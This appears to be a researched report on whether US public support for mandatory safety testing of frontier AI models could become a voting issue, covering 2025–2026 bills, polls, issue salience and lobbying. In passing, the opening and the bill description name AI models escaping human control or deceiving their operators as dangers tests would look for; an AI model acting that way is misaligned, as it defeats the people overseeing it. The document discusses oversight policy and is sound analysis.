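# Public support for AI safety testing as a voting issue in the United States

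## What would make support for AI testing count in elections?

AI safety testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or a tendency to escape its operators' control. A testing mandate is a law that requires developers to put frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, through such tests, usually before release. On May 7, 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety. The poll was sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life. Its *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82% of voters supported the proposal, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Yet Congress had passed no testing mandate by early December 2026, and in September no AI safety bill seemed to have a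 critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

A twenty-to-one margin could help politicians who back AI testing, but that depends on what the 82% would do about their opinion and what they think they are supporting.

### What a mandate requires

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one AI testing bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy run the tests, with outside assessors where feasible. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part. Testers would estimate how likely a model was to escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group.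 They would also look for serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market.

That bill would penalize developers for refusing the tests. A developer that stayed out of the program could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, while one whose model did badly would get a formal report. The bill would not keep a failed model off the market or require the testers to finish before release. The results would go into a plan for Congress, due within 360 days, which could recommend licensing or other permanent rules.

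Newer bills are stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and would require models to meet federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would leave the testing to independent organizations but require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organizations, but without binding federal safety standards.

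A requirement to publish a safety plan is less demanding. According to Roll Call, the earlier FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required large developers to publish a framework that covered, among other things, whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Outsiders can hold a company to a published plan, but if the law requires nothing more, the company still chooses the tests and judges the results.

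Voluntary testing can involve the same experts and tests as a mandate, but the developer may decline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary access. In May 2026, several leading developers agreed to give it access to models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on June 2. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and that the order authorizes no compulsory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalized the testing framework in August. They had still not published it on September 10,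 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That may be a fair description of practice, but a company can currently refuse testing without breaking the law.

An auditor typically checks whether a company has followed its own controls, and can do so long after a model has reached the public. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that included independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding," but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no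 deadline for the auditors to finish. The audits would become a testing mandate only if a law made them a condition of release.

Few people who answer a poll have these differences in mind. Shortly before YouGov ran its poll in May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the White House's plan to the approval of new drugs. A respondent who pictured that kind of approval and one who pictured a friendly review of the model by government engineers could both answer "support".

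### What a poll can and cannot pick up

Suppose, though, that a voter named Pat knows exactly what a mandate is and wants one. She is a 58-year-old bookkeeper at a lumber yard in western Michigan.

A pollster asks Pat whether the government should require safety tests before companies release powerful AI models, and she says yes. Her answer shows the direction of her opinion, which is all that a headline figure such as 82% measures. When asked how much she favors testing, she says strongly. She has read about an AI agent that broke into a company's computers, and she doesn't change her answer when the pollster suggests that testing might slow American firms down. The strength with which she holds her view is its intensity, which is separate from how high the issue ranks among her concerns.

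Now the pollster asks Pat an open-ended question, with no list of answers to choose from, about the most important problem facing the country. Pat, whose premium has just gone up again, says health insurance. Pressed for another, she says immigration. She doesn't think of AI. The issue has low salience for her, meaning that she seldom thinks about it, relative to other issues, when she judges candidates. If the pollster had asked her to rate the importance of AI safety, she would have said "very important" and meant it. People can call every issue important on a rating question because they don't have to choose between them.

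In November Pat votes for the party she has voted for since her twenties. Its House candidate has never mentioned AI, while the opponent supports mandatory AI testing. Pat noticed and approved of the opponent's position, but voting for the opponent would have meant voting against her views on health insurance. If the pollster had asked her in October whether support for AI testing would make her more likely to vote for a candidate, she would have said yes. That question asks people to predict their own behavior, and Pat's prediction would have been sincere but wrong. She has also never given money to a campaign over AI or called her representative's office about it.

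Pat is in both the 82% and the smaller group who feel strongly, but a lawmaker could ignore her on this subject and lose nothing.

Pat's neighbor might worry about AI every day and still not vote on it, because both candidates in the district promise testing. A software engineer might be a loyal partisan whose general-election vote is as fixed as Pat's, yet be known to her representative because she sends $500 to a primary candidate and calls Congress every month. Salience, an effect on the vote, and political action such as donating or calling can each occur without the others, so a survey that measures one of them is weak evidence for the rest.

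### Issue publics

Pat is outside what political scientists call an issue public, the minority of people who care enough about one issue to follow it and act on it. Philip Converse set out the idea in 1964, using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Answers to one question, about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which a core of people never changed their views and the rest answered as if at random.

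Converse used these patterns to roughly identify eight issue publics. None included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than a fifth of it. They also overlapped far less than one might expect. For example, someone absorbed by civil rights could be indifferent to foreign aid, or the reverse. He argued that a controversy changes votes or prompts letters to the editor only among members of its issue public.

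Converse tested whether bad question wording explained the unstable answers. He looked at how people answered the standard questions on subjects they had brought up themselves elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers were much more stable than other people's, although the wording was the same for everyone.

Converse found that answers were least stable on questions that were abstract, remote from daily life and did not indicate which social group would gain or lose. A rule on testing frontier models fits that description rather well. But people who answer at random split about evenly, and YouGov's respondents split 82% to 4%, so most probably do lean toward testing. The figure doesn't show how many had thought about the matter before YouGov asked, and an agreeable proposal will also draw support from people who have no settled view.

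*Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) examined issue publics, the groups of citizens who attach great personal importance to a particular policy issue. Their members tended to think about the issue often, hold their view for years, and choose between presidential candidates based on it. They also saw the candidates as further apart on that issue than other people did. Most Americans belonged to very few issue publics, and self-interest, social identity and cherished values determined which ones. For AI testing, this suggests looking for people whose work, group loyalties or moral convictions already give them a stake. The findings may apply less to House races, because Krosnick was writing about presidential candidates and voters hear far less about where House candidates stand.

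Heated debate in Washington is a poor sign that more voters have come to care strongly about an issue. The Republican campaign of 1952 ran on "Corruption, Korea and Communism", but voters interviewed that year talked readily about corruption and Korea and hardly at all about communism at home. Even during the televised hearings that were the climax of Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign, 30% of Americans could not name one member of Congress who was investigating domestic communism.

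A small group of voters who care strongly about one issue can still decide a close race. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 2% of them, or 6,000 people, will vote for whichever candidate supports a testing mandate. If half would have backed that candidate anyway, the other 3,000 switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. If another 4,000 voters are just as determined to stop a mandate, and half of them also switch, the net gain falls to 1,000 switchers and the margin moves by two-thirds of a point. A politician might therefore care less about the 82% than about the relative size of these two small groups.

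### From opinion to law

For voters' support to produce a law, they must first care about AI testing enough to weigh it when they choose a candidate. Pollsters can gauge this by asking how strongly people feel about testing or, as a stricter test, by asking them to rank issues or name them unprompted. Exit polls, which ask people who have just voted about their choices and reasons, come closest to the decision, but pollsters will learn nothing about AI from them if they leave it off the list of issues.

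Voters must also see a difference between the candidates, which can take very little information. In 1960 nearly the whole electorate learned that the Democratic candidate for president was Catholic, and that fact affected the votes even of people who barely followed politics. "She voted against testing AI" would be about as simple a message, if there were such a vote and someone paid to advertise it.

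In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented candidates whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much a stand on AI matters compared with party or a stand on abortion. But researchers tell every respondent the candidates' positions, which real campaigns seldom do. A rougher test, with real voters, is to look at races in which super PACs spent heavily over AI. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Their advertisements can tell voters where a candidate stands on AI, but if they attack the candidate over something else, the result is little evidence about support for testing.

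Voters also need to know whom to credit or blame, and on AI testing this is hard. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor. Without a floor vote, most members have no recorded position to defend. A representative can tell voters that he favors testing and that the leadership never brought up a bill, which may be true. The voluntary arrangements make it even harder to assign responsibility, because a voter who hears that the government examines new models, or that companies are hiring auditors, could reasonably suppose that the problem is being handled. The history of the bills matters because it shows who had the power to move them and whether voters could have found out.

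Finally, lawmakers must expect all this to happen, because they decide before the voters do. They can be wrong in either direction. A member of Congress may dismiss an issue public that exists, or may back a mandate to get ahead of anger that has not yet formed but might follow a serious accident. Members' statements and the bills they sponsor after an election give some idea of what they now expect, but members may act the same way whether they fear voters or a super PAC's money. Congress could also pass a mandate for reasons that have little to do with elections, such as a security scare or a bargain with the industry, without any change in how Pat votes.

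## How strongly do people hold the view that AI should be tested?

Voters from both parties backed testing in YouGov's May 2026 poll. According to the Institute for Family Studies, 90% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 supported the White House's plan to vet AI systems and 3% opposed it. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 79% supported it and 5% opposed it. YouGov presented the plan as the White House's own, which probably put off some Democrats. When it asked about evaluating AI systems without mentioning the White House, support rose to 88% for national security evaluations and 87% for evaluations of the effect on children and families, and Trump and Harris voters answered similarly. The institute has an interest in these results, since it opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws and wants safety tests to cover harm to families.

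A day after YouGov's poll, Morning Consult began a survey of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The toplines in the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) show that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The question had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to pick one of these answers. The group was not neutral on the issue, since it wrote to the White House to recommend mandatory testing the same week it released the poll, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

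The poll question closest to an actual testing mandate comes from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates government oversight of AI. On June 10–11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were not sure. Support was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans. The institute recruited respondents through online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The 4.2-point margin of error accounts for chance, but not for any differences between these volunteers and other voters.

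Voters supported AI testing before the White House took up the issue in the spring. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 79% of 1,700 registered voters said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 10% said they should not. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group, and most testing bills would require less than proof of safety.

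Pollsters with no stake in AI policy get similar numbers. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults conducted on September 24–27, 2026, found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026), writing for AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute, found that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Neither question was about testing itself, but few of the people who supported these measures would likely object to it.

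Support is no weaker where elections are close. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that voters preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation by 81% to 8% in the districts and 81% to 6% in the states. Few candidates campaign for no regulation at all, so these margins are weak evidence of how the same voters would divide in a real dispute over testing.

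A larger survey of competitive places covered a different kind of AI, programs that decide things like insurance claims, loans and job applications. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, interviewed 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 House districts in May and June. Support for making new programs of this kind pass a government test for bias, privacy and security ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 78% in a national sample of 2,509, according to *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The researchers were bound to find a good deal of agreement, because they chose questions about policies that had bipartisan support in earlier surveys, as they explain in *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026).

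### Strong and mild support

Some pollsters let people say whether they support a policy strongly or only somewhat, which is the simplest measure of intensity. Morning Consult did this when it asked the Republican voters about testing AI systems for national security risks before release, a plan it said Trump was considering. In June the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about independent review and about publishing test results, in a poll it paid for itself and reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). For comparison, the table includes a proposal unrelated to testing, a single national standard for AI models. It comes from the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for TechNet, an association of technology companies.

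| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Strongly for | Somewhat for | Somewhat against | Strongly against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Government testing before release | 47% | 30% | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Independent audits | 50% | 35% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
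| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review before deployment | 53% | 36% | 11% in all | – | – |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Publishing safety-test results | 55% | 34% | 8% | 3% | – |
| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Single national AI standard | 32% | 37% | 8% | 5% | 19% |

Among the Republicans surveyed, the majority who supported government testing held their view more strongly than the minority who opposed it. Of the supporters, 61% were strongly in favor, while 39% of opponents were strongly opposed. For audits the shares were 59% and 30%, and for publishing test results they were 61% and 27%. Few respondents were opposed (92 on testing and 56 on audits), so the percentages for opponents are rough. Support for a national standard was milder, with 47% of supporters strongly in favor.

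Still, answering "strongly" takes no more effort than answering "somewhat". Morning Consult also asked the Republicans whether Trump should negotiate an agreement on AI rules with China, and 47% were strongly in favor and 30% somewhat, exactly as for testing. It is hard to believe that nearly half of Republican voters had a firm, considered view on a hypothetical negotiation. Both questions mentioned Trump, so some of his supporters may have been expressing confidence in him. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question on audits did not mention him and drew slightly more strong support.

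Many people also say they have no opinion when a poll offers that option. Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of one of Anthropic's models, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies and 35% were not sure. The 89% who supported independent review must include many who had given the subject little thought, though a person can know nothing about a particular dispute and still sincerely want someone to check AI models.

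People can want AI tested without being unhappy with current policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, using a panel recruited by random sampling. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% too much. By June and July the figures were 68%, 22% and 8%, according to the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Most polls on testing find more than 68% support, so some supporters probably aren't dissatisfied with current policy, and they are unlikely to put pressure on Congress.

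Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, described a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. A Democratic and a Republican firm drew the sample at random from a national voter file in May. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. The question asked voters to rate urgency, and it covered all AI regulation, which many people might take to mean deepfakes or jobs. The 40% is therefore a generous estimate of how many voters felt real urgency about testing.

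Older people feel more strongly than younger people. In the Fox poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought regulation was extremely or very urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Verasight found that 63% of adults over 65 strongly supported publishing test results, compared with 47% of those under 30. Likely voters over 65 supported the AI Policy Institute's testing bill by 83% to 4%, while those aged 18 to 34 supported it by only 46% to 32%. The younger group had only 215 people, and inattentive panel members may have inflated the opposition, although the institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, 74% of those under 30 said there was too little regulation, slightly more than among the over-65s.

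### Counterarguments and costs

The AI Policy Institute's June poll helps show how well people's opinions hold up when challenged, because it gave them an argument on each side or made them choose between two policies. Its most lopsided result came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and a policy of no regulation that would hold only the people who use AI legally responsible. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose the standards by 78% to 8%.

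A choice between required and voluntary government review is a better test, because Trump's executive order of June 2 had just made review voluntary. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The 71% support for the testing bill also came after respondents were given the counterargument that the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

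Support was lowest, though still a clear majority at 59% to 23%, when the institute described the testing the government was already doing with AI companies and mentioned the criticism that this gave officials too much influence over private firms. Republicans backed this program more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to trust the Trump administration to run it.

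The same poll shows that a forced choice reveals little about how strongly people hold a view. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban, so most of its earlier supporters were evidently happy with something milder. Required testing did much better against its own milder alternative, voluntary review. But the institute didn't offer anything in between, such as independent audits that companies had publicly promised to undergo, which a politician who wanted to avoid a mandate could well propose.

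Voters also care who does the testing. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology. Respondents could choose more than one kind of tester, and 72% accepted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. If those views hold, a bill that relies on outside organizations, such as the MONITOR Act, would be easier to defend than one that puts government evaluators inside companies.

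The most common argument against a mandate is that it would slow American companies down, and several pollsters have asked about this tradeoff. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Fox's respondents put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

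These majorities might shrink if the argument were about losing to China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that nobody asked respondents to rank the two. The AI Policy Institute came closer to testing this trade-off by asking voters to choose between reviewing models for serious risks and helping American companies develop AI quickly, after explaining that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors. Voters chose review by 69% to 19%. That margin might not hold in a campaign, where opponents' advertisements would make the argument about foreign competition more bluntly and repeat it for weeks.

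The Program for Public Consultation does the most to expose people to both sides. In its in-depth surveys, respondents read a briefing and evaluate arguments for and against a proposal before they give a final answer. In its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 79% favored a government-run test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives. The researchers compared this to the testing of new drugs, which probably raised support. Commenting on a survey of 1,202 adults from the summer of 2025, the program's director, Steven Kull, said that the public was wary of regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. That survey was again about AI decisions in areas like health care and banking, so it shows that support for testing AI can hold up after people consider both sides, but not that support for testing frontier models would.

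Details may reduce support more than arguments do. In July 2026 the MassINC Polling Group asked Massachusetts voters about a state bill that would require large developers to write safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider, among other things, outside audits. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that 75% supported the bill strongly or somewhat, but support for nine specific rules averaged only 56%. The rules included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which has long backed stronger oversight than many of its competitors, paid for the poll. The gap might partly reflect how MassINC listed the rules, and a safety framework isn't a testing mandate. But a member of Congress could reasonably expect to lose some of the 82% once a bill includes deadlines and penalties.

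None of these questions asked people to give up anything themselves. Slower innovation is a loss to someone else, or to the country in general. A pollster could ask whether people would still want testing if it meant waiting three months for a better version of an AI tool they use at work, or paying $5 more a month for it. Their answers would be more informative than another poll finding that people strongly support testing.

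### Do supporters act on their opinion?

The AI Policy Institute's June questionnaire and Morning Consult's two polls had no questions about contacting officials, donating or protesting, so they can't be used to estimate how many supporters of testing are like Pat, the bookkeeper, who feels strongly but has never called her representative about it. This is a serious gap, because calls and donations are the kind of evidence of strong feeling that politicians notice.

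Some supporters of testing are organized. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies the White House, and the AI Policy Network, a sister organization of the AI Policy Institute, does advocacy. Both can claim to speak for a majority, but a letter from a nonprofit's staff is not evidence that constituents care enough to write in large numbers themselves.

Voters' feelings about AI can turn into strong opposition when they attach to something local, such as a data center. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 31% of adults strongly opposed new data centers in their area and only 7% strongly supported them. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% would oppose one in their community, up from 65% in March. According to Claims Journal, many candidates from both parties were by then running against the expansion of AI, partly because of data centers.

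Far more than 31% of adults told Verasight that they strongly supported independent review of AI models. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Annenberg's on data centers, because Annenberg let people answer "neither" and 30% did. But the difference in political effect probably has less to do with how strongly people feel than with the nature of the issue. A proposed data center has a specific location, may raise electric bills, and often needs a permit that a local official can refuse, while people who want AI models tested have no obvious place to complain.

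Some of the anger about data centers might be a demand for AI rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements, support for the ban fell to 38%. Those requirements included job protections such as worker retraining, so it isn't clear how much of the 19-point drop was due to the safety requirements. But the drop suggests that supporters of testing could recruit people who first got involved because of a local data center.

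### Why a small opposition can be a strong one

In a sample of 1,000, the 4% who opposed the White House's plan are about 40 people. Most of them probably have no connection to the AI industry and don't plan to act on their view. The opponents who matter to Congress are the companies that would have to comply with a mandate, their trade associations and their investors, and a public opinion poll can't measure their opposition.

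Suppose that a mandate would cost each of five companies $40 million a year, and that 80 million adults would each consider it worth $20 a year. The public's total stake is then $1.6 billion, eight times the companies' $200 million. But a company that spends $1 million on lobbying comes out ahead within a year if this lowers the bill's chances by more than 2.5 percentage points. A supporter would get the benefit of the law whether or not she spent an evening writing to her representative, and her letter would barely change the odds. So the companies hire lobbyists, and most of the 80 million do nothing. Supporters can overcome this, as members of many large movements have, but they need organizers, money and a reason to care about more than their own $20. They also have some of the industry's money and expertise on their side, because Anthropic supports oversight.

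Organized opponents can appeal to voters' support for a single national AI policy without having to convince them that testing is a bad idea. In the TechNet poll, 71% preferred a single national policy to separate policies in 50 states, and this rose to 75% after several questions about the harm that conflicting state laws might do to startups and to competition with China. Yet when the AI Policy Institute asked about preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate until Congress passed a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit.

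These answers are compatible, since many people seem to want national rules eventually and state rules in the meantime. But each sponsor can cite its own majority to Congress. A member who would rather not vote on testing can accurately say that voters want one national standard, and then support a bill that overrides state laws without requiring any testing.

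## Where does AI rank among the issues voters care about?

Between 1% and 81% of Americans treat AI as an important political issue, depending on how pollsters ask. The low figures come from questions that make people choose a single issue, and the high ones from questions that let them call as many issues important as they like. Questions that force a choice are a better guide to whether a member of Congress could lose votes by ignoring AI testing, because elections also force a choice, but they can understate an issue's importance.

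### Naming, picking and rating

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 adults from July 6 to 12, 2026, and asked about half of them (1,793 people) to name the one issue they would most like to hear their district's candidates for Congress talk about. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), Daniller, Cerda and colleagues report that 2%, or roughly 36 people, named technology or AI. By comparison, 27% named an economic issue, 7% immigration, 7% government ethics, and 4% healthcare. More than a quarter did not name an issue. Among those who did, about 3% named technology or AI.

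Gallup asks a broader question every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It has no separate category for AI and counts answers about AI as concern about the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that category at 1% or less in every month from April to October 2026. Some respondents in that category may have had social media or smartphones in mind, so AI's share could be smaller. Gallup's question also requires stronger concern than Pew's, since a person can want to hear candidates discuss AI without considering it the country's most important problem.

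People who choose from a list rarely choose AI either. In May 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) shows that 1% chose AI, compared with 15% for government corruption and 5% for the integrity of elections. Housing also got 1%, although 64% of adults told Pew in July they were very concerned about its cost. People worried about housing costs probably chose a broader issue, and some people worried about AI may have done the same.

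In October, NBC News offered voters a narrower option, AI data centers, and 3% chose it as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. A plurality chose the cost of living. Voters who wanted AI models tested but didn't object to data centers had little reason to choose that option, so the 3% is poor evidence of whether support for testing is high or low. Reason argued that the figure was more impressive than it looked, because nobody would have chosen data centers in 2024 and anger about them feeds a wider anger about prices. That is fair, but the argument about prices could also be made about anything else that raises them, including the war with Iran.

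An issue's share of responses depends heavily on whether the pollster lists it. Pew put its July question to the other half of its sample, 1,761 adults, with five issues to choose from and a space for anything else. Healthcare got 19%, compared with 4% in the half that answered in their own words. About 30% of that half had named an issue that wasn't on the list, but only 8% of those given the list used the space. AI wasn't listed, and most people who would have named it seem to have chosen one of Pew's five issues instead. AI wouldn't necessarily gain as much as healthcare if more pollsters listed it, since 1% chose it when Navigator did.

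Rating questions produce much higher numbers for nearly every issue. From September 28 to October 4, Pew asked 3,917 registered voters how important various issues were to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). The table shows those ratings alongside the two July results.

| Issue | Named it in their own words (adults, July) | Chose it from a list (adults, July) | Rated it very important (registered voters, Sept.–Oct.) |
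|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |

More than six in ten voters called education very important, but only 1% of adults named it when they had to come up with an issue themselves. A gap this large is normal, so high ratings for AI are not a sign of hidden strength as an issue. People may still care about AI even if few name it in response to open-ended questions.

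The highest rating for AI comes from the Rainey Center, a public policy organization. In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined regulation with jobs, so a voter who cared only about jobs had reason to agree. It also didn't specify what the plan should contain, so a candidate who intended to override state AI laws and require no testing would still have a clear plan.

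Ratings are more informative when a pollster asks the same question about many issues, because the issues can then be ranked. In July, 49% of adults told Pew they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. More were very concerned about the cost of healthcare (69%), food and consumer goods (66%), housing (64%), gasoline (56%) and electricity (54%). Fewer were very concerned about people being unable to find work (44%) or about the stock market (18%). AI was in the lower middle of this list of economic concerns, well above where it ranks when people can choose only one issue.

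People answer rating questions rather loosely. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats. In the survey, 52% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question specified AI as the cause, 56% were concerned. The risk of losing a job to AI cannot be greater than the risk of losing one for any reason, so the second figure should not have been higher. Some people were evidently reacting to the mention of AI more than estimating the risk to their own household.

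Questions that allow a single answer miss the issues a person ranks second or third. If 2% of voters put AI first and another 15% put it second, an open-ended question like Pew's would show only the 2%. Pollsters could fix this by asking voters for their top three issues. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), from Punchbowl News, asked senior congressional staff to guess what voters' top three would be. Only 6% included AI or data centers, but these guesses don't measure voters' own priorities.

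### What people mean by AI as an issue

Many people who are worried about AI have concerns that mandatory testing of frontier models would do little to address.

Jobs are the most widespread concern. In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer openings because of AI, and the same share were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. Another 77% worried that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete. That smaller group may matter more politically, since self-interest is one reason people join an issue public. But safety testing may not address worries about jobs, because a model can pass every test for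 dangerous abilities and still replace workers. Supporters of the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have some answer to this, since it would require testers to look for serious damage to the labor market.

Blue Rose told its audience that too many conversations about AI concern policy specifics, timelines and regulation, and that voters want to know who is looking out for them. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to campaign on testing. The firm mostly asked about jobs and affordability, however, so it was likely to find that people were concerned about those issues. A candidate could still follow its advice by arguing that testing would stop powerful companies from risking everyone else's safety. It is unclear whether that argument would work, but a pollster could test it fairly cheaply.

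Data centers are a more local concern, and voters mostly object to them because they could raise electricity prices, according to Reason. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of registered voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. A candidate can satisfy these voters by opposing a data center without taking a position on the AI it runs, and a testing mandate would not lower their electricity bills.

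Parents' worries about chatbots and children are harder to find in the rankings. They appear in questions about specific policies, such as YouGov's May question about evaluating AI systems for their effects on children and families. A parent with this worry might name "social media" or "schools" as her issue, and a pollster might then count her answer under social issues or education.

Few people seem to treat an AI catastrophe as a pressing problem, although many find the idea alarming when a pollster brings it up. In January 2026 Blue Rose asked whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful, and people chose harmful by 69% to 17%. The question didn't measure how likely people think such an AI is or how often they think about it. In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of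 human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42% and AI got 4%, which also put AI behind climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid impact.

Rethink Priorities also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worrying about AI in daily life than expecting extinction was. The researchers suggested that job losses and other social harms are easier to picture than the end of humanity, even for people who believe in both. If so, advocates of testing who talk mainly about extinction are emphasizing the danger that voters find hardest to keep in mind. They might do better to talk about a cyberattack on a hospital or a power company, a danger that testers would also look for.

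Because people's concerns about AI are so mixed, pollsters may miss some of them. Someone who is afraid of losing her job to AI may say "jobs", and someone who blames a data center for his electric bill may say "prices". In July, Pew counted 1% of the open-ended answers under jobs and 14% under the cost of living and wages. If all of the jobs answers and a tenth of the cost-of-living answers were really about AI, AI's total would rise from 2% to a little over 4%, level with healthcare and foreign policy but still far behind the economy as a whole.

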